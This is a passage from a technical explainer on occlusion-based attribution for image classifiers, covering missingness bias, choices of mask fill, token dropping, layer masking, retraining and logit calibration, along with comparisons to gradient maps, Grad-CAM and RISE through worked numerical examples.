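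In another experiment, the absence of a feature predicted the label. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured marker and no malignant one did. With ordinary training, the network relied on the marker. They trained a second network with a penalty for using the marker as evidence for "benign". It reached 77% accuracy on photographs without markers, but when they added markers to the malignant lesions, it got only 17% of those right, apparently because it still treated a missing marker as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the marker's effect on the "malignant" score as well raised the 17% to 43%. It also raised accuracy on photographs without markers to 81%, which matched a network trained on unbiased data. The marker probably still had some effect, since the network got fewer than half of the marked malignant lesions right.

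A classifier may treat the absence of a marker as evidence that a lesion is malignant. An occlusion test on a malignant lesion can't reveal this, because there is no marker to hide. Hesse and colleagues propose tracking a class's score on images of other classes. For an occlusion test, this means hiding the marker on a benign lesion and checking whether the "malignant" logit rises. The test uses the logit because the probability of "malignant" could rise merely because "benign" had lost support. Choosing the images is harder, since each ImageNet class has 999 alternatives and the tester has to include one that contains the missing feature.

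### Hiding regions together

A more direct way to handle redundancy is to hide both faces at once. The "Pomeranian" probability then falls by 0.80, which makes the dogs' importance obvious. If the tester doesn't know where the duplicates are, an image divided into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs to try. That is practical for one photograph, but testing pairs fails if there are three Pomeranians, because hiding any two faces leaves the third visible. Trying all combinations of 49 squares would take $2^{49}$ runs, or about 18,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

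Search methods try only promising combinations. A greedy search adds whichever region helps most at each step, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of regions. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that such a search can miss regions that are only useful together. One of their remedies starts with larger groups of regions and tests these singly and in pairs. However, the groups can mix parts of the object with bits of background, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to separate object from context. Shitole and colleagues instead display many combinations in a graph that starts from several sufficient sets and shows how the probability falls as squares are hidden. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw these graphs were better than people who saw ordinary attribution maps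 at predicting which of two partly hidden images would score higher.

The result of an occlusion test also depends on whether the hidden area is scattered or in one piece. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) found that many small masks hurt a Swin transformer more than one solid mask that hid the same share of the image. This may matter for a result in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Confidence fell more slowly when the pixels that attribution maps ranked highest were removed than when random pixels were. The average remaining confidence was 0.356 and 0.340 for two kinds of map, and 0.225 for the random control. The paper suggests that the evidence is spread over the whole leaf, so a compact piece can be removed with little effect. That is plausible, but if the random control scattered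 its holes across the leaf, the scattering may have caused part of its larger drop in confidence.

### Interactions between pairs

A pair test can also measure how strongly two regions depend on each other. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the regions in $S$ are visible. For regions $A$ and $B$, with the rest of the image left intact, the interaction is

$$I = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

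For the two faces, this is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80. A value of zero means that the regions' contributions add up. A positive value means that the regions contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, as when a classifier needs both a bird shape and water. Plain occlusion doesn't produce such a number because it assigns values only to single regions, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out.

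The Shapley interaction index, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes, averages this difference over different selections of the other regions. With three Pomeranians, the interaction of two faces is 0 when the third is visible and −0.80 when it is hidden, so the index is −0.40. The index detects redundancy that hiding regions in pairs misses, but it takes much more computation.

A negative interaction can come from interference as well as redundancy. Suppose a dog's face alone gives 0.90, a hat alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.50, against 0.10 for neither. The interaction is −0.40, the same as for a pair of faces among three, but the hat interferes with the face and can't replace it. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore proposes checking directly whether either feature alone nearly suffices, and whether both together score about the same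 as the stronger one.

The result also depends on whether the score is a probability or a logit. Suppose each of two faces adds 5 to a "Pomeranian" logit that starts at 0, and the only rival has a logit of 1. The probability is 0.27 with no face, 0.98 with one and 0.9999 with two. On the probability scale, the interaction is −0.70, so the faces look redundant. On the logit scale, it is 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0, because the classifier adds the two faces' contributions. The apparent redundancy comes entirely from the softmax.

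### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For an image, it is the average score drop that a region causes over all possible orders of removal. The two faces have only two orders:

| Order of removal | Drop from the left face | Drop from the right face |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right, then left | 0.80 | 0 |
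| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each face gets 0.40, and together they account for the full drop of 0.80. For $n$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ are still visible after region $i$ has gone. Plain occlusion uses just one of these terms, the one in which region $i$ goes first, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. For the faces, that term is 0.

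The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each region, so computing exact values is infeasible for most images. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) applies Shapley values to an image with 247 regions, which have about $2 \times 10^{74}$ possible combinations. Testers therefore sample random orders. With 49 squares, each order takes 49 runs after the intact image, so a thousand orders take 49,000 runs. Most of the sampled images have many regions hidden at once, so the values depend more on the fill than an ordinary occlusion map does.

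Shapley values also don't show how regions interact. Two faces that each contribute 0.40 independently get the same values as two redundant faces, because the method divides every interaction equally among the regions involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) shows. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) measures interactions separately for this reason. Shapley values don't help when a classifier relies on the absence of a feature, either. They add up to the difference between the intact image and the fully masked one. In the invented Border Collie classifier, the logit of 2 that a Leonberger's snout would cancel is present for both images, so it drops out of that difference.

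## Is the drop caused by the lost content or by the mask?

MathWorks' *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity* starts with a photograph of a man playing a French horn, which the convolutional network ResNet-50 labels correctly. A grey square 71 pixels wide, placed slightly right of centre, changes the label to "notebook". When the same square covers the man's head, the label stays "French horn".

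The first square probably both hid something the network needed and added evidence for the wrong label, "notebook". In a scan of all 50,176 positions, the "French horn" probability was lowest when the square covered the valves and valve slides, which is evidence of the first effect. The second effect is likely because the photograph contains no notebook, and a flat grey square with straight edges looks a little like one.

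Suppose, for example, that hiding the valves lowers the "French horn" logit from 8 to 4, and that a grey square anywhere in the image raises the logit for "notebook", the only rival class, from 1 to 5.

| Image | "French horn" logit | "Notebook" logit | "French horn" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Square over the head | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Square over the valves | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |
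| Valves gone, square ignored | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |

The square over the valves lowers the probability by 0.73. If the network could ignore the square, losing the valves would lower the probability by only 0.05. The square over the head also lowers it by only 0.05, so that test doesn't reveal that the square itself can cause a large drop.

### Why a masked image is an unusual input

Training adjusts a network's weights until the network labels the training images correctly, but puts few limits on its output for very different images, called out-of-distribution inputs. A masked photograph is often such an input because perfectly uniform squares are rare in photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a mask's fill is uninformative only if the model has learned in training that it is.

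A convolutional network can't skip the hidden region either, because its filters need a number at every pixel. The measured score drop therefore has two parts:

$$D(r) = \underbrace{f_c(x) - g_c(x \text{ without } r)}_{\text{lost content}} + \underbrace{g_c(x \text{ without } r) - f_c(x \text{ with } r \text{ filled})}_{\text{effect of the mask}}$$

Here $g_c$ is the score that the classifier would give if it could ignore region $r$. Nobody can measure $g_c$ directly on an ordinary convolutional network, so the test yields only the sum. The mask's part can be negative, for example when a black fill looks like part of a black object.

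### Missingness bias and its measure

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the mask's effect missingness bias, a systematic change in predictions caused by how pixels are hidden rather than by the loss of what they showed. This bias is hard to separate from the effect of lost content in a single photograph. It can be detected across many photographs, because random losses should push predictions towards many different labels, while a bias pushes them towards the same few.

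Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another. Let $q_c$ be the share of clean images that the classifier labels $c$, and $p_c$ the share of masked images that it labels $c$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

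The divergence is zero if each label's share is the same for the clean and masked images. Suppose a classifier labels half of the clean images "duck" and half "goose", but labels 90% of the masked copies "duck". The divergence is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

The measure compares only the total number of images given each label. If masking swapped the labels of equal numbers of ducks and geese, the divergence would be zero even though all of those labels had changed. The measure can also count sensible answers as bias. When masks hide many of the ducks but leave the water, the classifier may label more images "lakeside", which fits what is still visible.

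Jain and colleagues instead reported the entropy of the predicted classes, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is high when the predictions are spread evenly. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $C$ classes, the divergence equals $\log C - H(p)$, so a drop in entropy is an equal rise in divergence. This is a good approximation for ImageNet's validation set because it has the same number of images in each class.

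### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order, with the most salient first, or with the least salient first. A saliency map from a ResNet-50 set the order for both networks, so both lost the same patches. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S they used token dropping, which removes the patches from the input.

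As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly. ResNet-50's labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost content. In one example, ResNet-50 mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm as "jigsaw puzzle", "cliff dwelling" and the like, whichever patches were missing. ViT-S labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug".

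A changed label can still be reasonable, so Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels had little relation to the old ones. The pattern was similar for other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

These results probably overstate the problem for a simple occlusion test, which hides only one square. Small black squares scattered over a grid resemble a crossword puzzle, and the bias was weaker with very large patches. The results apply more directly to methods that hide many regions at once, such as Shapley values.

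One of their experiments bears more directly on whether a classifier uses an object or its context. They took 21,634 photographs containing people from MS-COCO, where an image can have several labels, and covered the people with black boxes where they didn't overlap another object. ResNet-50 changed its labels for the other objects more often than ViT-S did. This may be partly because ResNet-50 learned to rely more on people as context, for instance to recognise a skateboard. But the black boxes could also produce the difference.

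### Explanations that depend on the colour of the mask

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a widely used attribution method that works by hiding regions. It makes many copies of an image, switches a random selection of regions off in each copy, and records the classifier's score. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$f_c \approx w_0 + w_1 m_1 + \dots + w_n m_n$$

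Here $m_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if hidden, and the weight $w_i$ is the region's importance. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image and fitted the weights with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Like Shapley values, these weights come from many combinations of hidden regions, so they can reflect some redundancy between regions but also depend heavily on the fill.

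To test how much the fill colour matters, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full. For every pair of colours, they compared the lists of the most important patches using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would score about 0.05. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random ones. For ViT-S with token dropping, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens uses no fill colour, so this agreement isn't evidence that the explanations were right.

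Jain and colleagues got better evidence by removing the highest-ranked patches and counting how often the label changed. They ranked patches in four ways: by explanations of the network itself, of a copy trained from a different random start, and of the other architecture, and at random. On ResNet-50, the label changed about equally fast with all four rankings, while on ViT-S it changed fastest with the network's own explanations. The black patches apparently did so much damage on ResNet-50 that it mattered little which patches were missing.

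### Choosing a different fill

The easiest remedy is to change the fill. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the dataset's average colour, a random colour per image and a random colour per pixel, and found much the same bias. Blurring the hidden patches reduced the bias, but blur leaves some of the content, and they could still roughly guess the label of a completely blurred photograph. A small drop under blur may therefore mean only that the blurred content was enough for the classifier.

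In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that grey masks worked better than black ones. They also found cases where the mask's colour itself suggested a class. When they blacked out the birds in photographs of prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse", and it classified blacked-out bee-eaters as kites or vultures.

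Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, compared four constant fills on three convolutional networks and three datasets, using 150 images from each dataset. For each image, they searched for a minimal set of pixels that kept the original label when they masked everything else. No fill was consistently best. In a photograph of an ibex, the sets found with constant fills contained none of the animal, yet the network still labelled the masked images "ibex". The fill made up nearly all of those images, so the result does not prove that the network identified the ibex from its surroundings.

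Even so, the sets found with different fills overlapped, with Dice scores between 0.56 and 0.78 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets). Jain and colleagues found much less agreement between colours, although they used a different method and mostly different networks.

Specialised images limit the choice of fill value further. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) considers satellite and aerial images, where zero has no physical meaning in a thermal band and is unrealistic in a near-infrared band because some radiation is always present. A common compromise is to fill the masked area with a typical value from the training data. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses the median of each colour channel to reduce the artefacts that zeros can cause.

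Inpainting replaces the region with plausible content from a generative model. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses it instead of grey, black or blurred regions because those make wildlife images unrealistic. However, the generative model may restore what the tester meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which uses inpainting within LIME, enlarges the mask to make this less likely. A larger mask also removes more of the surroundings, which is a problem when they are the context being tested.

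Repeating a test with black, grey and blur triples the number of runs, which is practical for a few images. A drop that appears with only one fill may be caused by the mask, so a drop that appears with all three is better evidence that the lost content matters. However, black and grey squares both have sharp edges, which may explain part of their agreement.

### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer makes it possible to remove a region without painting over it. Each token carries a code for the position of its square, and the attention layers mix the tokens through a weighted sum:

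$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

The vector $v_j$ holds the information from token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it. A black square still produces a token, which adds a term to this sum. With token dropping, the tester deletes the token before the first attention layer, so its term disappears and the remaining weights again add up to 1. The other tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has the position of each visible square.

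The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than that of *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which says that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias altogether. An image with missing tokens still differs from the complete images used to train most transformers. Jain and colleagues checked whether this matters by training another ViT-S with half the tokens missing. It behaved much like the original, so the missing tokens probably did little harm. They also tried black patches on the original ViT-S and found far less bias than in ResNet-50, though more than with token dropping. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

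Token dropping is also coarse. If a mask covers part of a 16-pixel square, the tester has to remove the whole square or leave it. Jain and colleagues removed every square that the mask touched, which can take away a strip of water along with the duck. The method can't be used to test convolutional networks.

### Layer masking and switched-off activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give convolutional networks something similar. It passes both the image and the mask through the network, and at each convolutional or small pooling layer it does the following:

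1. Set the hidden cells of the layer's input to zero.
2. Fill hidden cells next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours, and continue inwards until the border is as wide as the layer's filter. A hidden cell next to visible values of 4, 6 and 8 gets 6.
3. Run the layer as usual on this padded input.
4. Update the mask, so that an output cell counts as visible if at least one of the cells it came from was visible.

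As a formula, a layer $g_k$ with a filter of width $k$ becomes

$$g_{k,m}(x, m) = \bigl(g_k(\text{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is 1 for visible cells and 0 for hidden ones, and taking the maximum over each filter position carries out step 4. The padding avoids a sudden jump to zero, which would trigger the filters that respond to edges. Near the end, the network averages each feature map into one number. Layer masking divides this average by the visible share of the map, so that hidden cells don't make every feature look weak.

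Balasubramanian and Feizi tested ResNet-50 by hiding a growing share of each image and plotting its accuracy. The area under that curve is roughly the average accuracy over all masking levels. With random masking, it depended heavily on the shape of the hidden pieces:

| Pieces hidden in random order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 patches | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Superpixels (SLIC algorithm) | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
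| Superpixels (Quickshift algorithm) | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |

Layer masking changes little from row to row, while black and grey masking do much worse with square patches, so the regular grid of squares seems to cause a good part of the damage. This fits another result, in which grey patches scattered at random hurt more than patches that covered the most salient regions first (area 0.374). Salient regions tend to be next to each other, so their masks form a block and look less like a maze.

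High accuracy under masking doesn't prove that a method removes a region cleanly, because a method that leaked hidden content would also score well. Layer masking sets the hidden pixels to zero before the first filter, so leaked pixels can't explain its scores. But its padding extends nearby colours into the gap, which is a crude kind of inpainting.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also report that LIME's scores matched object outlines better with layer masking. With square patches, the alignment score was 0.250 for layer masking, 0.078 for grey and 0.020 for black. This is weak evidence about whether a classifier uses the object, because it relies on the assumption that a good explanation should point to the object.

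Chanchal and colleagues object that a network modified for layer masking may give different outputs even when nothing is hidden, so the tester would be examining a slightly different classifier. Their method, ConvAD, leaves the output for an intact image unchanged. It tracks which cells of each layer come from the hidden region and sets them to zero at several points in the network. To test it, they pasted the minimal pixel sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the label stayed the same. Sets found with ConvAD were 30 to 40% better on average than those found with other methods.

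At the edge of the mask, where one filter covers both visible and hidden cells, ConvAD's threshold has to keep or discard the mixed output as a whole. Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge that hidden content can leak through. The zeros inside the network are also still inputs to later filters, so ConvAD replaces a fill in the image with a fill in the feature maps, which may well do less harm but isn't the same as an absent region.

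### Retraining on masked images

A network that has seen masks in training is less likely to mistake a mask for a notebook. Hooker and colleagues used this idea in ROAR (remove and retrain), a test of attribution maps. They replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the average colour in both the training and test images, then train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall sharply.

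Their control with random pixels shows how misleading masks can be. The original ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information to label most of the images, although the original network could hardly use it.

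Missingness bias may not explain the whole 63-point gap, because the new network may have learned cues that the original one ignored. Hooker and colleagues concede that they evaluate a different model from the one they started with. This is a serious problem for testing whether a classifier uses the object or its context. If the original network relies on the water and the tester greys out the water in all the training images, the new network may learn to recognise ducks by their bills. That would show that ducks can be recognised without water, but the original network could still depend on the water.

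Jain and colleagues used a lighter version, training a new ResNet-50 once with half of the patches blacked out at random. Its labels flipped less easily, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones, but these results are for the new network rather than the original.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle, though both were chosen at random. They also applied a Gaussian blur to various attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Occlusion maps made with large patches are already smooth, so ROAR may well give them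 better scores for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits $z$ for a masked image and applies a linear correction:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ can rescale and mix the logits, and $b$ can shift each one. The paper chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image predicts the label the network gave the clean image. Four classes require only 20 parameters, which can be fitted in seconds. ImageNet's 1,000 classes require about a million, which makes overfitting likely without further restrictions. The bias caused by masking grows with the hidden area, so the paper recommends a separate correction for each masking level.

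They tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, as well as on medical text and tables. For the images, they used a vision transformer and masked patches by blacking them out. On the brain scans, masking pushed the model's predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. MCal reduced the KL divergence. With several corrections, it often did better than retraining or token masking, but with a single correction for all masking levels it usually did worse than retraining.

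Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, meaning that it affects the output and not the network's deeper processing. A good argument for this is that a linear correction has no access to the image, so if it recovers correct labels for new masked scans, the mask must have distorted the logits without removing the evidence from them. They also report that the correction improves accuracy at all masking levels.

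But MCal is trained to match the clean prediction, whatever the mask hides. If a mask covers the whole tumour, MCal learns to answer "tumour" for that scan anyway. For example, suppose a scan has log-odds of 4 for "tumour" and every mask lowers them by 1 through missingness bias. Suppose also that hiding the tumour removes another 5 units of real evidence, and that masked healthy scans have log-odds of −5.

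| Hidden region | Log-odds without correction | Log-odds after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 (no shift) |
| Healthy tissue | 3 | 6 |
| Tumour | −2 | 1 |

A shift of 1 would cancel the bias exactly. A shift of 3 fits the training target better, because it gives every masked tumour scan the label "tumour" while the masked healthy scans stay at −2 and keep the label "healthy". But the test would then make it look as if the classifier doesn't need the tumour, when the label it assigns depends on the tumour.

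In this example, both masked scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking of regions doesn't change. A constant shift can't change which region has the largest drop in log-odds when all the patches are the same size, though it can affect whether a region seems necessary for the label. The full matrix $W$ can also change the ranking.

MCal's low divergence is not strong evidence that the bias is superficial, because a correction that matches the clean labels also matches their frequencies. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, although a correction could also raise accuracy by guessing the diagnosis from what surrounds a hidden tumour. A fairer test would fit MCal only on masks that leave the tumour visible, then test it on masks that cover the tumour. Since the image experiments used a transformer, they don't show that a linear correction could fix ResNet-50's mistaken "crossword puzzle"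 predictions. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

### Networks trained with erased patches

Jain and colleagues trained their networks on images altered by little more than random cropping and mirroring, so the training images didn't include black squares. Many later training recipes erase parts of the images, usually with grey, to make networks more robust. With these recipes, the network being tested has itself been trained on masked images, whereas ROAR creates a substitute model.

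Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained in this way and found that greying out large parts of the image did far less damage. When they masked objects, accuracy with grey was comparable to or higher than accuracy with layer masking. The failures in the 2022 experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a network trained this way will behave. But Balasubramanian and Feizi call this training only a partial solution, because the outline of a mask can still reveal the object. The training may also protect less against fills and patch sizes it didn't include, so the tester should find out which ones were used in training before choosing a fill.

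Training with erased patches makes a network rely on more than an object's most distinctive part, so masking one patch tends to lower its score only slightly, even when the mask adds no bias. The extra evidence may come from the rest of the duck or from the water, and a flat occlusion map can't show which.

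## When is occlusion better than other attribution maps?

An attribution map assigns parts of an image a share in the classifier's output, and an occlusion map is one kind. Occlusion is usually the better choice when the question is about a particular region and other people need to check the answer. Other kinds of map are usually better for screening thousands of images or picking out fine detail.

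Occlusion needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even on a model available only as an online service. It measures how much the score changes when part of the image is hidden. A result such as "hiding the centre lowered the duck probability from 0.90 to 0.20" has a clear meaning, unlike a red area on most other maps. A reader who doubts one cell of the map can check it by running the classifier twice, with and without that part of the image hidden.

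Against this, the test takes dozens to thousands of runs per image, and it can't separate things much smaller than the patch.

### Gradient maps

A gradient map measures how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the class score near an image $x$ with a linear formula:

$$f_c(x') \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

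Backpropagation, which works from the output back to the pixels, computes every $w_i$ in a single pass. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute $w_i$ among its three colour values. This method doesn't cover any part of the image, so it has no mask problem.

A gradient map measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing that pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) object in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that for a linear classifier the gradient is the same for every image. Suppose the "duck" logit is $2a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two pixels, and this image has $a = 4$ and $b = 0$. The gradient map ranks $b$ first, although $b$ adds nothing to the logit here. Hiding $a$ with black (0) lowers the logit by 8, and hiding $b$ doesn't change it. But with a grey fill of 2, hiding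 $a$ lowers the logit by 4 and hiding $b$ raises it by 6, so the occlusion result depends on the fill even in this simple case.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* describes these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell of every feature map.
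3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: $L = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the network VGG-16, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

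The averaging in step 3 can put importance in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has two active cells, both with value 1, and the gradients are 3 for the left cell and −1 for the right. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally, although the right one lowers the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives an example in which Grad-CAM suggests that a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone. HiResCAM, the method the paper proposes, shows that the network also used other parts of the image. If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM provably marks the locations that the network used.

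*Grad-CAM* uses occlusion maps as the standard for faithfulness. On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful, which may be right, but 0.254 is a low correlation, so a Grad-CAM map is a poor substitute for an occlusion map of the same image.

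### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once and average the results:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random position. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to black, and record the class probability.
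4. Repeat with thousands of masks, and give each pixel the average probability of the masked images in which it was visible.

With $N$ masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the value of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot m_n)\, m_n(i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average visibility of a pixel.

RISE can find redundant evidence that a single patch misses. In the photograph of two Pomeranians, either face is enough for a probability of 0.90, and hiding both lowers it to 0.10. If the random masks leave each face visible half the time, the average probability over masks that leave a given pixel visible is 0.90 for pixels on either face. For pixels on the lawn it is 0.70, because a quarter of the masks hide both faces. The faces therefore score 0.20 higher than the lawn, whereas hiding one face at a time doesn't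 change the probability.

RISE also doesn't give irrelevant pixels a value of zero. In the example, the lawn's 0.70 is just the average score over all masks. RISE depends more on the fill than a simple occlusion test, because about half of each image is dark.

### Optimised masks

Instead of trying fixed or random masks, a tester can search for the smallest one that has a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations start from

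$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f_c(x \text{ blurred where } m \text{ is low})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an untouched pixel and 0 for a fully blurred one. The first term penalises large masks, and the second rewards a low class score. Gradient descent improves the mask over 300 rounds. In the reverse version, the search looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, so it looks for sufficient evidence instead of necessary evidence.

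This search easily finds masks that fool the network. In one example, the mask painted swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the object, a pole, in place. Fong and Vedaldi therefore shift the mask slightly at random, build it on a coarse grid and penalise irregular shapes.

The result still depends on how heavily the formula penalises size and irregularity. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the visible area instead. For each area $a$, such as 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, they search for the smooth mask that keeps the score highest:

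$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \text{ smooth, area } a} f_c(x \text{ blurred outside } m)$$

They then report the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the intact image. They call it extremal because no smaller mask does as well, but this is true only among the smooth masks they allow, and only if the search finds the best one. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph. The blur may have removed evidence against "porcupine", or the masked image may have exaggerated the evidence for it.

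| Method | Access to the network | Computation per image | Hides pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | no |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and feature maps | one forward and part of a backward pass | no |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel patch, stride 8 | outputs only | 441 runs | yes |
| RISE | outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | yes |
| Meaningful perturbation | gradients | 300 rounds | yes |
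| Extremal perturbation | gradients | 1,600 rounds for each area | yes |

The last four methods all have the mask problem, as do LIME and sampled Shapley values.

### Pointing at the object and drawing a box

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the right class. Fong and Vedaldi ran it with the network GoogLeNet on about 20,000 COCO photographs. The difficult photographs contain at least two classes, and the target class fills less than a quarter of the image. In a separate test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the marked area and counted an error if this box overlapped too little with the true one. The last column gives each method's lowest error over three ways of drawing the box.

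| Method | Hits, all | Hits, difficult | Box errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.9% | 17.9% | – |
| Gradient map | 36.4% | 28.2% | 41.7% |
| Meaningful perturbation | 37.5% | 30.6% | 43.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1% | 30.6% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion, 35-pixel squares | 44.5% | 36.5% | 48.6% |
| Occlusion, soft blurred discs | 45.4% | 37.5% | – |

The ranking of the four methods evaluated on both tests reverses completely from one test to the other. Occlusion's highest point fell on the object most often, but its boxes were the least accurate. One likely reason is the halo around the object in an occlusion map, which makes the box too large but has little effect on the highest point. A gradient map has no halo, but its highest point can be a stray pixel. Of all the methods in the pointing game, contrastive excitation backpropagation scored highest, with 51.0%. It passes the class score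 back through the layers and subtracts the signal for other classes.

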